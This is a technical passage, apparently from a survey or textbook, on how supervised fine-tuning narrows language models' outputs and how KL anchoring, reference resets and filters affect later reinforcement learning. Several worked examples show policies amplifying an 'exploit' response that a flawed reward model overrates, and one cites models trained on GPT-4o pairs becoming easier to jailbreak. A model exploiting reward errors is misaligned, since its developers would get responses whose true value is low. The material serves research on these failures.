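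Expert answers usually differ from the model's own, but not always in a way that makes a useful preference pair. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o's answers to safety prompts as the preferred side and answers from the model being trained as the rejected side. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on pairs of their own answers ranked by a reward model. Pairs that combined human-preferred answers with the model's own also did worse than pairs made only of the model's own answers.

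*More is Less* attributes this to superficial cues. If GPT-4o writes every preferred answer, the model can reduce the loss by favoring GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer safe. The choice of pairs made little difference on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

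## How fine-tuning on demonstrations can narrow the reference

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can make other good responses harder to sample. A model's probabilities for all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so raising the probability of demonstrated responses lowers the total probability of the rest. The responses that become less likely are often gibberish, and the model is better without them, but they can also include useful answers that nobody demonstrated.

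The SFT loss on a demonstration is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This loss keeps falling as p rises, even after the response has become easy to sample. Suppose a model already gives a demonstrated answer a probability of 0.5, so that 16 samples will almost certainly contain it. Raising p to 0.9 still reduces the loss by 0.59. If the probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion, a useful alternative falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and its chance of appearing in 16 samples falls from 81% to 28%.

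*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma et al., 2026) describes the same process one token at a time. At each position, the SFT loss is smallest when the demonstrated token has probability 1 and every other token has probability 0, even if several others were plausible under the pretrained model. GIFT instead trains toward a target that adds a constant b to the demonstrated token's score and keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. If the pretrained model gives the demonstrated token 20% and a good alternative 30%, then with b = 3 the target gives them 83% and 6%. As b grows, the alternative's probability approaches zero and the target approaches that of standard SFT.

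After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six benchmarks when it started from GIFT and 55.1% when it started from standard SFT. Before reinforcement learning, standard SFT had scored slightly higher at pass@1. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over all tokens, made results worse. This suggests that the benefit comes from keeping the pretrained model's preferences among alternatives rather than from randomness itself.

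### Narrowing, overfitting and forgetting

A narrowed model has fewer ways of answering the kind of prompt it trained on, though it may predict new demonstrations better than before and keep its other skills. Narrowing therefore differs from two better-known side effects of fine-tuning, overfitting and forgetting. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training demonstrations but gets worse at predicting new ones. It forgets when training on one task, such as mathematics, damages its ability at unrelated tasks.

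The side effects can occur together, and a smaller update may reduce more than one of them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities with about the same performance on the target task. Narrowing can also spread beyond the demonstrated prompts. *Light-IF* (2025), a paper on following complex instructions, reports that SFT also lowered the model's output entropy on prompts outside the training set, which hurt later reinforcement learning.

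### How one sample can improve while sixteen get worse

Suppose that 95% of prompts need answer A and 5% need answer B, and that the model can't yet distinguish the two types, so it gives the same probabilities on every prompt. The pretrained model gives each answer 40% and errors the remaining 20%. The table shows what happens if SFT matches the frequencies in the demonstrations, and if it favors A even more than they do.

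| | Before SFT | SFT matches the frequencies | Overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 40% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Probability of B | 40% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1, all prompts | 40% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| Pass@16, all prompts | 99.97% | 97.8% | 95.1% |
| Pass@16, prompts that need B | 99.97% | 56% | 1.6% |
| Loss on new demonstrations | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Pass@1 rises throughout because always answering A is the best strategy for a model that gets one attempt and can't tell which prompts need B. Pass@16 falls only slightly on average because those prompts are rare, but it collapses on them. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to recognize these prompts only if it first had samples in which B earns a reward.

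The loss on new demonstrations is lowest in the middle column, so measuring it can detect the overtraining that pass@1 does not show. It cannot detect the narrowing that occurs when SFT fits the demonstrations correctly.

Narrowing also makes useful comparisons rarer. To learn from a preference label that B is right for a prompt, the model usually needs a pair in which exactly one answer is B. Two random samples form such a pair 48% of the time before SFT, 9.5% in the middle column, and 0.2% after overtraining.

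### Filtering out demonstrations that the model has already learned

*TailSFT*, by Sadhika Malladi and colleagues, proposes a small change to SFT that is meant to limit narrowing:

1. Before training, record the starting model's average loss per token on each demonstration.
2. For each small batch, calculate how much the loss on each demonstration has fallen since then.
3. Leave out a set fraction of the batch, choosing the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most.
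4. Train on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

A demonstration whose loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 is a better candidate for removal than one whose loss has fallen from 0.3 to 0.25, even though the second has the lower loss. The filter reduces the pressure that takes probability away from undemonstrated responses, but it doesn't directly protect any of them.

Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on a version of Chen and colleagues' graph task, in which the demonstrator follows one rule on most graphs and the opposite rule on the rest. In their version, each graph had eight valid paths, and the small transformer had been pretrained on one of them, chosen at random. Standard SFT had the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but all three versions of filtering had much higher pass@8. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because every SFT batch contained newly generated graphs.

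In this task, *TailSFT* did slightly worse than filters that used only the current loss. A perfectly pretrained model would give each valid path a probability of 1/8 on every graph, so the starting loss doesn't indicate which demonstrations have more room to improve. Malladi and colleagues also chose each filter's setting by its final pass@8, which favors the filters on that measure.

Their theorem concerns a case where the starting probabilities are informative. It assumes that the target policy keeps only the rewarded responses and preserves their relative probabilities under the starting model. If rewarded responses have a total probability of 1% at the start, the target multiplies each of them by 100. The theorem compares three ways of learning from a sample of the target's responses:

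- standard SFT;
- an absolute filter, which stops training on a response once its probability reaches a fixed level;
- a relative filter, which stops once the probability has risen by a fixed factor from its starting value.

With the best choice of factor, the relative filter covers the target at least as well as standard SFT and the best absolute filter, and strictly better in some problems. Standard SFT can do worse because it copies the frequencies in the sample, so it may give too little probability to a good response that appeared only once.

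The theorem depends largely on its assumption about the target. In the 1% example, the starting model never underweights a target response by more than a factor of 100, so it already has perfect coverage for any sampling budget N above 100, and the best relative filter leaves it unchanged. The theorem therefore explains how filtering can preserve coverage that a model already has. It doesn't justify filtering demonstrations of something the model almost never does, such as WebGPT's browser commands. It is also limited to a single prompt and a fixed stopping factor, while the practical method drops a fixed fraction of every batch.

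### Results on OLMo-3

Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets, and tested it on 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Filtering gave higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of them, but higher pass@1 in only nine. The largest gain in pass@16 was 16.8 points, on CruxEval-O, where the model must predict the output of a short program. Standard SFT on the BigCode dataset lowered pass@16 there from 32.1% to 24.2%, while *TailSFT* raised it to 41.0%.

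That comparison changed the learning rate as well as the filter. For BigCode and Magicoder, another coding dataset, the standard runs used a learning rate of 0.00003 and the filtered runs 0.00002. On CruxEval-O, filtering out just one BigCode demonstration in eight at the lower rate already gave 39.8%, which suggests the lower rate may account for much of the gain. The remaining eight combinations used the same rate for both methods, and filtering improved pass@16 in five of them, by 1.2 to 4.3 points.

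The coding benchmark MBPP+ shows the trade-off more clearly, because Malladi and colleagues ran standard SFT at several rates.

| SFT on BigCode | Pass@1 on MBPP+ | Pass@16 on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8% | 75.9% |
| Standard, rate 0.00003 | 53.0% | 74.7% |
| Standard, rate 0.00002 | 52.6% | 76.7% |
| *TailSFT*, rate 0.00002 | 51.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard, rate 0.00001 | 47.5% | 79.5% |

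At the same learning rate, filtering added 2.1 points to pass@16, about half the difference in the main comparison. Standard SFT at the lowest rate matched the filter's coverage, but its pass@1 was 4 points lower. For Magicoder, pass@16 was 2 points higher at the lowest rate than with the filter, and pass@1 was 1.5 points lower. A lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before adding a filter.

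Malladi and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints in the main comparison. They used GRPO with automatic checks, no KL penalty and no learned reward model. Each cell below gives the result for standard SFT, then for *TailSFT*.

| SFT data and test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
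| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |
| Mathematics, hardest MATH problems | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |

*TailSFT* finished ahead in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On MBPP+, all three filtered models were worse than their standard counterparts at pass@1 before reinforcement learning and better afterwards, so choosing by the earlier pass@1 scores would have meant picking the wrong starting point each time. The three comparisons with equal learning rates, OpenCodeInstruct and the two mathematics tests, still show gains of 1.2 to 2.6 points. The standard checkpoint trained at the lowest learning rate did not go through reinforcement learning, and it might have done just as well.

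### When demonstrations add more coverage than they remove

Filtering also makes the model learn useful new responses more slowly. SFT on OpenCodeInstruct raised pass@16 on HumanEval+, another coding benchmark, from 79.3% to 86.0% without the filter, but only to 83.2% with it.

Malladi and colleagues propose a coverage ratio to predict when filtering will help. They take the problems that the base model solves within 16 samples between 5% and 95% of the time. For each, they estimate pass@16 before and after standard SFT from the model's pass@1. The ratio is

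total decrease on problems that got worse / total increase on problems that got better.

If ten problems lose 30 percentage points each and five gain 20 points each, the ratio of losses to gains is 300/100, or 3. A ratio above 1 means SFT removed more coverage than it added on problems the base model could already reach.

The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 settings. In ten of those 11, filtering improved pass@16 on the reachable problems, and in the other it left pass@16 essentially unchanged. Filtering helped less reliably when the ratio was below 1. Several settings improved, but HumanEval+ after OpenCodeInstruct, with a ratio of 0.23, got worse. Calculating the ratio requires a standard SFT run and problems with checkable answers, and for AIME it is calculated from only 16 problems. A developer could use it after a first SFT run to decide whether a second, filtered run is worthwhile.

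### Choosing a checkpoint for the next stage

Developers can also keep the ordinary loss and choose more carefully among the models it produces. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to test which measurements after SFT predict performance after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, varying the amount of data, the number of passes, and whether the demonstrations were short, long or randomly selected. They then ran GRPO and averaged the results over seven math benchmarks.

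The Mistral model's SFT score rose for up to four passes over the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. In most experiments, two passes over half the demonstrations still beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest demonstrations raised the SFT score fastest but led to a worse final model than training on a random selection.

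The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means the predicted order of the models was exactly right.

| What varied, and the model | Pass@1 | Loss on held-out demonstrations | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes, Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of demonstrations, Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
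| Choice of demonstrations, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entries in the last two rows because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Kang and colleagues left the Qwen3 model out of these calculations. SFT raised the model's score substantially, but its scores after reinforcement learning changed little with the amount of data and fell with repeated passes. The correlations therefore come from models that benefited from the demonstrations.

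The variety of the model's output is a signal that takes less compute to measure. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, tracked entropy and self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's samples overlap. The checkpoint with the best score was often a poor start for reinforcement learning because it had drifted too far from the base model, even before ordinary overfitting began. Checkpoints at peak diversity consistently led to better final results. They also designed a loss that adjusts itself during training and, according to Machine Heart's *SFT Scores Don't Predict RL Potential*, gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently.

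Answer quality has to be tested separately from diversity. In the A-and-B example, output is most varied before SFT, when a fifth of it is errors, and a model that writes random text would be even more varied. But starting with higher entropy can lead to better results later, even when early scores are lower. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT moves the model. Its models began reinforcement learning slowly but later overtook models that started from standard SFT.

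### Reweighting demonstrations by what the model would do next

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different diagnosis. They argue that some demonstrations teach steps that are useful only with a continuation the model is unlikely to produce. Their method, PEAR, needs the probabilities that the demonstrating model gave to its own tokens. In one version, the weight of the token at position t is

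∏ over j > t of π(y_j) / π_demo(y_j),

apart from a discount for distant tokens and limits on extreme values. The product covers only the tokens after t. Suppose that after a certain step the demonstrator continues in a particular way with probability 0.72, but the model in training would do so with probability 0.02. The step then has a weight of about 0.03, because the model would rarely follow it up in the same way during reinforcement learning.

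Zhang and colleagues compared 19 models trained with different SFT losses on logic puzzles, using about 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning. PEAR's largest gain over standard SFT on the puzzles was also with Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@1 rose from 13.1% to 38.3%. On AIME 2025, pass@8 rose from 5% to 35% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are the best cases among six models, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

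### Where the findings conflict

These papers agree that the model with the best score after SFT is not reliably the best starting point for reinforcement learning, but they disagree about what to measure instead. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 ranks models almost perfectly, while Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k does not always preserve the ranking. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues changed the data and the length of training but kept the same loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the loss. Pass@k measures whether successes appear, but the loss may also affect how readily the model learns from them. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) similarly points to lost plasticity, a reduced ability to keep learning.

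Held-out loss is also ambiguous. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, a rising loss signaled a worse starting point, but in the graph task, the models with better coverage had higher loss. The A-and-B example shows how both can happen. Held-out loss rises with overtraining, but it is also higher for a model that keeps a wider range of answers than for one that matches the demonstrations.

PEAR and *TailSFT* treat difficult demonstrations in nearly opposite ways. *TailSFT* concentrates on those where the model has made the least progress. The version of PEAR that weights whole responses uses the inverse of the ratio in the coverage profile, so a response that the model underweights 1,000-fold has a weight of about 1/1,000 before any limits apply. This version therefore barely trains on a response that would count as missing in the coverage profile. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token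 Masking* (2026) is closer to PEAR. It skips imitation on tokens with high entropy and high KL divergence, and reports higher pass@k for k above 32 and better results after reinforcement learning.

Whether to train on a demonstration may depend on whether the model can carry out the demonstrated method. If a small model can't, learning the first steps takes probability away from methods it could finish. But when the model can carry out the method and has rarely tried it, leaving out the demonstration misses a chance to make that method more likely. A developer could test this by giving the model the opening of a demonstration and checking how often it reaches a correct answer.

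Researchers also disagree about how long SFT should last. Li and colleagues favor a short stage, but *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025) reports that prolonged SFT was crucial for large gains in mathematics, even though performance could dip in the first passes. Malladi and colleagues point out that this recipe relies on SFT for accuracy and uses reinforcement learning mainly to shorten the answers. It therefore has less need for varied samples.

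Changing the demonstrations may avoid part of the problem. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) enriched the SFT data before reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite this as a case where exploratory examples lowered the score after SFT but improved the final model.

### When narrowing is the purpose

Most of these experiments use automatic checks, and there is little evidence from models trained on human preferences. Malladi and colleagues used no learned reward, and Kang and colleagues left DPO to future work. Zhang and colleagues report that PEAR also works for instruction following, and Zhao and colleagues tested GIFT on open-ended questions, but neither result shows how narrowing affects learning from human comparisons.

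When training a model on preferences, developers often want to remove some of the pretrained model's behaviors. The demonstrations in *Constitutional AI* made compliance with harmful requests less likely, and ordinary chat demonstrations make incoherent answers rare. A filter that preserves the starting model's habits could also preserve these unwanted behaviors. Pass@k on mathematics would not detect this harm, because a wrong solution doesn't lower the score if another sample is correct, while one dangerous answer among 16 may matter a great deal.

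Narrowing also limits the damage from errors in a learned reward model. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful response a reward of 1 and every other response 0, and the KL weight β is 0.1. If the reference gives the harmful response a probability of 0.0001, the ideal optimized policy gives it 69%. If demonstrations have reduced that probability to one in a billion, the optimized policy gives it only 0.002%. Narrowing can suppress a good response in the same way if the demonstrations omit it.

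## Choosing what the optimized policy is anchored to

When demonstrations have made a useful response rare, using the resulting model as the reference makes that response hard to recover. Preference optimization seldom samples it, and the KL penalty discourages making it common again. Suppose the pretrained model gives a useful answer a probability of 10% and SFT reduces this to 0.01%. The chance that 64 samples contain the answer falls from 99.9% to 0.6%. With β at 0.1, the penalty for raising the answer's probability to one half grows from 0.05 to 0.39, which is large if rewards range from 0 to 1.

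These problems compound over successive batches. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives how a single GRPO update changes each response's probability. A response that is missing from the batch has no reward term of its own, but the KL term still pulls its probability toward its value under the reference model. If an earlier batch made a useful response more likely, the KL term therefore removes part of that gain whenever a later batch lacks that response.

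### The case for a narrow anchor

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses like the SFT model's own, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could calculate the "gold" reward of any response. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then took a policy fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations and optimized it against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

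For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R = d · (a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

and a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a larger b means that the policy can move less far before further training does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

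In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to this picture. They model the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference, and the reward model has seen M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

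σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Making one response nearly certain requires a divergence of about log(1/q), where q is its probability under the reference. A budget of log(pM) therefore allows this only for responses with a reference probability of at least about 1/(pM). If demonstrations have lowered a good response's probability to one in a million, it would take roughly a million relevant comparisons to justify the divergence needed to restore it.

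Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish very quickly, but it doesn't firmly establish the exact formula. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

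Neither study shows that a KL penalty is the best way to keep the policy close to the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. The run ended at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Weakening the penalty

Lowering β makes it easier to restore a missing response, but also easier to amplify responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose the reference model gives a useful response a probability of 0.01% and an exploit 0.0001%. The learned reward is 1 for the useful response, 1.5 for the exploit and 0 for everything else, while the exploit's true reward is 0. The table shows the ideal policy for the learned reward.

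| Reference's probability for the useful response | β | Useful response after optimization | Exploit after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 34% | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.07% |

As β falls, the true reward rises, then collapses once the exploit's higher score outweighs its rarity. Demonstrating the useful response until the reference gives it 1% probability works much better than any of these changes to β. However, this requires knowing which response is missing, and developers often don't know.

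### Dropping the penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for reinforcement learning, removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

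The main argument for a narrow anchor no longer applies when the reward is reliable. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a small testbed for reinforcement learning, training without a KL penalty kept improving the model when it used the true reward. With a learned reward, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the model began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty did not solve this problem, because a strong penalty blocked learning and a weak one still allowed the decline.

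Even with checkable answers, the evidence on dropping the penalty is mixed. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of DeepSeek-R1 replications, the developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that its AIME score stopped improving. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images did better on reasoning tests without the penalty but worse on general benchmarks.

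In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suggest that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models that have had no SFT. They started from a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept the penalty, with a weight β of 0.0001. Skywork-OR1's experiment is a counterexample, because it started from a larger model fine-tuned in the same way. The size of β may matter more than the kind of starting model. When β is 0.0001, a divergence of 100 adds a penalty of only 0.01, so the penalty can steady training without greatly restricting how far the model moves from the reference.

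Recipes for models that use tools have moved toward a different constraint. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the main danger in long tool-using tasks is a gap between the policy being updated and the slightly different one that generated the samples. GLM-5's developers, for example, ignore any token whose probability differs more than twofold between their training and sampling software. This helps keep training stable, but it does not keep the model near its demonstrations.

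### Starting from one checkpoint and anchoring to another

Developers can start training from one model and measure the penalty against another, but both models need good coverage. In the original worked example, the weaker reference gives the target response a probability of 0.000001, which limits the ideal policy to 2% when β is 0.1. If training kept this anchor but started from a checkpoint that already gave the target 10%, reaching the optimum would lower the target's probability to 2%, even though it is the best response. If training instead started from the weaker model and used the stronger checkpoint as the anchor, the optimum would give the target a high probability, but the samples would almost never contain it.

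Separate checkpoints are more useful when the anchor holds something that the starting model has lost. GLM-5's developers found that training on one goal after another can erode earlier skills. In their final stage, they therefore started from the latest model and used the final checkpoints of earlier SFT and reinforcement-learning stages as teachers. The model writes a response, and each token's training signal is

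log(π_teacher / π_model),

which is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the model does. The prompts come from each teacher's own training set, so the model moves toward different checkpoints on different kinds of task. Unlike a KL penalty during optimization, this repairs the damage afterwards.

### Anchoring to a mixture

A developer who wants to keep both the pretrained model's variety and the SFT model's habits could anchor to an equal mixture of the two:

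π_mix(y|x) = ½·π_base(y|x) + ½·π_SFT(y|x).

To sample from it, one picks a model at random for each prompt and lets that model write the whole response. The mixture gives every response at least half the larger of its two probabilities. For any target policy, it follows that

π_target/π_mix ≤ 2 · min(π_target/π_base, π_target/π_SFT).

The mixture can therefore underweight a response by a factor of N only if both models underweight it by a factor of at least N/2. Taking logarithms shows that the KL divergence from any policy to the mixture exceeds the policy's divergence from the closer model by at most log 2 (0.69). When β is 0.1, a policy that copies the SFT model has a KL penalty of at most 0.07.

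The guarantee depends on averaging the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose the pretrained model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.99, while the SFT model gives each one 0.01. The pretrained model produces the response 37% of the time, so the mixture produces it at least 18% of the time. Averaging the two models' probabilities at every token instead would give each token a probability of 0.5 and the whole response a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰.

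Averaging the models' weights carries no guarantee either, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Consider a toy model with two possible tokens, where the first token's score relative to the second is w₁·w₂ − 5. A model with both weights at 3 and a model with both at −3 each give the first token a probability of 98%. Averaging their weights gives zeros, which lowers that probability to 0.7%.

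Splitting the divergence penalty equally between the two models also differs from using a mixture as the anchor. The split penalty makes the anchor proportional to the geometric mean, √(π_base·π_SFT), so a response remains unlikely if it has a very low probability under either model. If the two probabilities are 1% and 0.0001%, the geometric mean is 0.01% before rescaling, while an equal mixture gives about 0.5%.

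A true mixture restores unwanted responses as readily as wanted ones. In the example with the exploit, suppose the pretrained model assigns 2% probability to the useful response and 0.1% to the exploit. Anchoring to the mixture with β at 0.2 raises the useful response's probability after optimization from 1.5% to 44%, but it also raises the exploit's from 0.2% to 27%. The mixture is therefore most attractive when the reward is reliable and the pretrained model has few dangerous behaviors.

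### Resetting the reference during training

Another option is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while rewarding shorter answers, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The moving reference limits how much the policy changes at each step but not how much it changes over the whole of training.

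Liu, Diao and colleagues used resets when the KL term began to dominate the loss and progress slowed. Extending their first run caused a sharp drop in performance on Codeforces, a programming test. They then reset both the reference model and the optimizer's state, kept the other settings unchanged, and validation scores improved again. Because they reset both together, the experiment can't show how much the new reference contributed.

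If every round of training reached its exact optimum, resetting the reference would have the same final effect as weakening the penalty. After t rounds, the policy would be proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) · exp(t·r(x,y)/β),

which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/t. Four rounds at β = 0.2 therefore end at the same policy as one run at 0.05, with the exploit at 99.5%. The advantage of resets lies in how training gets there.

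### How training can lose the best response

Huang and colleagues proved that training can be inefficient even from a good starting model. They studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, on a problem with a single prompt. The best response has reward 1, a runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε, and at least 1/ε other responses have reward 0. The starting model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and spreads the remaining half over the others. This is a good starting point because the best response turns up once in six samples on average.

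Training can nonetheless make it extremely rare. Before the policy can come within ε of the highest reward and stay there, it must pass through a point where finding the best response takes between

e^(1/(4√ε)) / 7 and 3 · e^(1/(4√ε))

samples on average. The average reward keeps rising all the way to that point. The whole process takes at least e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630·α·√ε) steps, where α is the learning rate. The theorem covers any ε up to 1/64 and any learning rate up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model. Sampling noise plays no part, because the gradients are exact.

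These are the theorem's numbers for a learning rate of 1/5:

| ε | Reward of the runner-up | Samples needed to find the best response at the low point | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 2 to 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10 billion to 220 billion | 57 billion |

The result is very weak at an accuracy of 1%. The striking figures in the last row are for a policy that would lose only 0.0003 in reward if it always gave the runner-up. Few developers would notice that, so the theorem is better evidence that collapse is possible than that it usually causes a large loss of reward.

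Huang and colleagues also simulated a version with a larger gap, which makes the mechanism easier to see. The runner-up has reward 0.8, and the starting model gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the runner-up 1/3. In this kind of model, each step changes a response's score by

learning rate × its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

At the start, the average reward is 0.33. With a learning rate of 1, the best response's score rises by 0.04 and the runner-up's by 0.16. Both are better than average, but the runner-up gains nearly four times as much because it is more common. As the runner-up becomes more probable, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best response is still better than average by 0.2, but its update is that advantage multiplied by its tiny probability, so it recovers very slowly and the average reward stays near 0.8 for a long time.

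A penalty toward the starting model does little to prevent this. In the theorem's problem, β can be at most about 2.2ε, because a larger penalty would keep the policy from getting within ε of the highest reward. When β is 0.001, a thousandfold fall in the best response's probability adds only 0.007 to its effective reward. The penalty has a strong effect only after the policy has lost most of its coverage. Online versions of DPO that keep a fixed reference have the same optimum and can have the same problem.

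Resets allow a much stronger penalty, because each round only has to improve slightly on the previous one. In the simulation, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With a penalty about 30 times as strong, it took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10. If each round is solved exactly, the best response becomes more likely each round, and after t rounds the reward is within β·log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the starting model's response coverage.

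Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that the final reward still comes within β·log(2C)/T of the maximum after T rounds if each round ends close enough to its optimum. For most prompts, every intermediate policy also gives the optimal responses at least half their starting probability. These conditions are hard to meet. With a coverage of 16 and 100 rounds, each round must end within a KL divergence of about 0.00000002 of its optimum, and even then the guarantee of preserved coverage applies to only 79% of prompts. Current recipes often take one to four gradient steps per round.

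Their guarantees for complete algorithms also require softmax-linear policies, in which a response's score and reward are separate weighted sums of the same fixed features. Training a language model changes the features too. The analysis treats each response as a single unit, so it doesn't describe long exchanges with tools. It also takes the reward as given, so it doesn't cover errors in a learned reward.

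### What a moving anchor does to the demonstrations' influence

For stylized PPO with resets, the bound on the number of gradient steps is proportional to the starting model's response coverage value, so demonstrations that halve this value also halve the bound. With a fixed reference, the same improvement may be lost if training then makes the best response less likely, which can happen even while the reward rises. Developers therefore need to measure coverage during optimization as well as after SFT, for example by tracking pass@k or the probabilities of known good answers.

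Resets preserve good responses by letting the policy move further in total from the original reference, but this also weakens any restraint the demonstrations imposed. In the earlier safety example, demonstrations had reduced the probability of a harmful response to one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly gave that response a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy gives it a probability of only 0.002% after one round. If the reference is reset after each round, the probability rises to 33% after a second exact round and more than 99.9% after a third, even though every round applies the same penalty.

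One safeguard is to update the reward model whenever the reference changes. Huang and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematics model, reset the reference when they retrained their reward model. New comparisons between the current policy's responses can expose an exploit of the reward model before the next round of training makes it common. A developer who resets the reference should also keep measuring the policy's divergence from the original SFT model, because divergence from the latest reference returns to zero at every reset.
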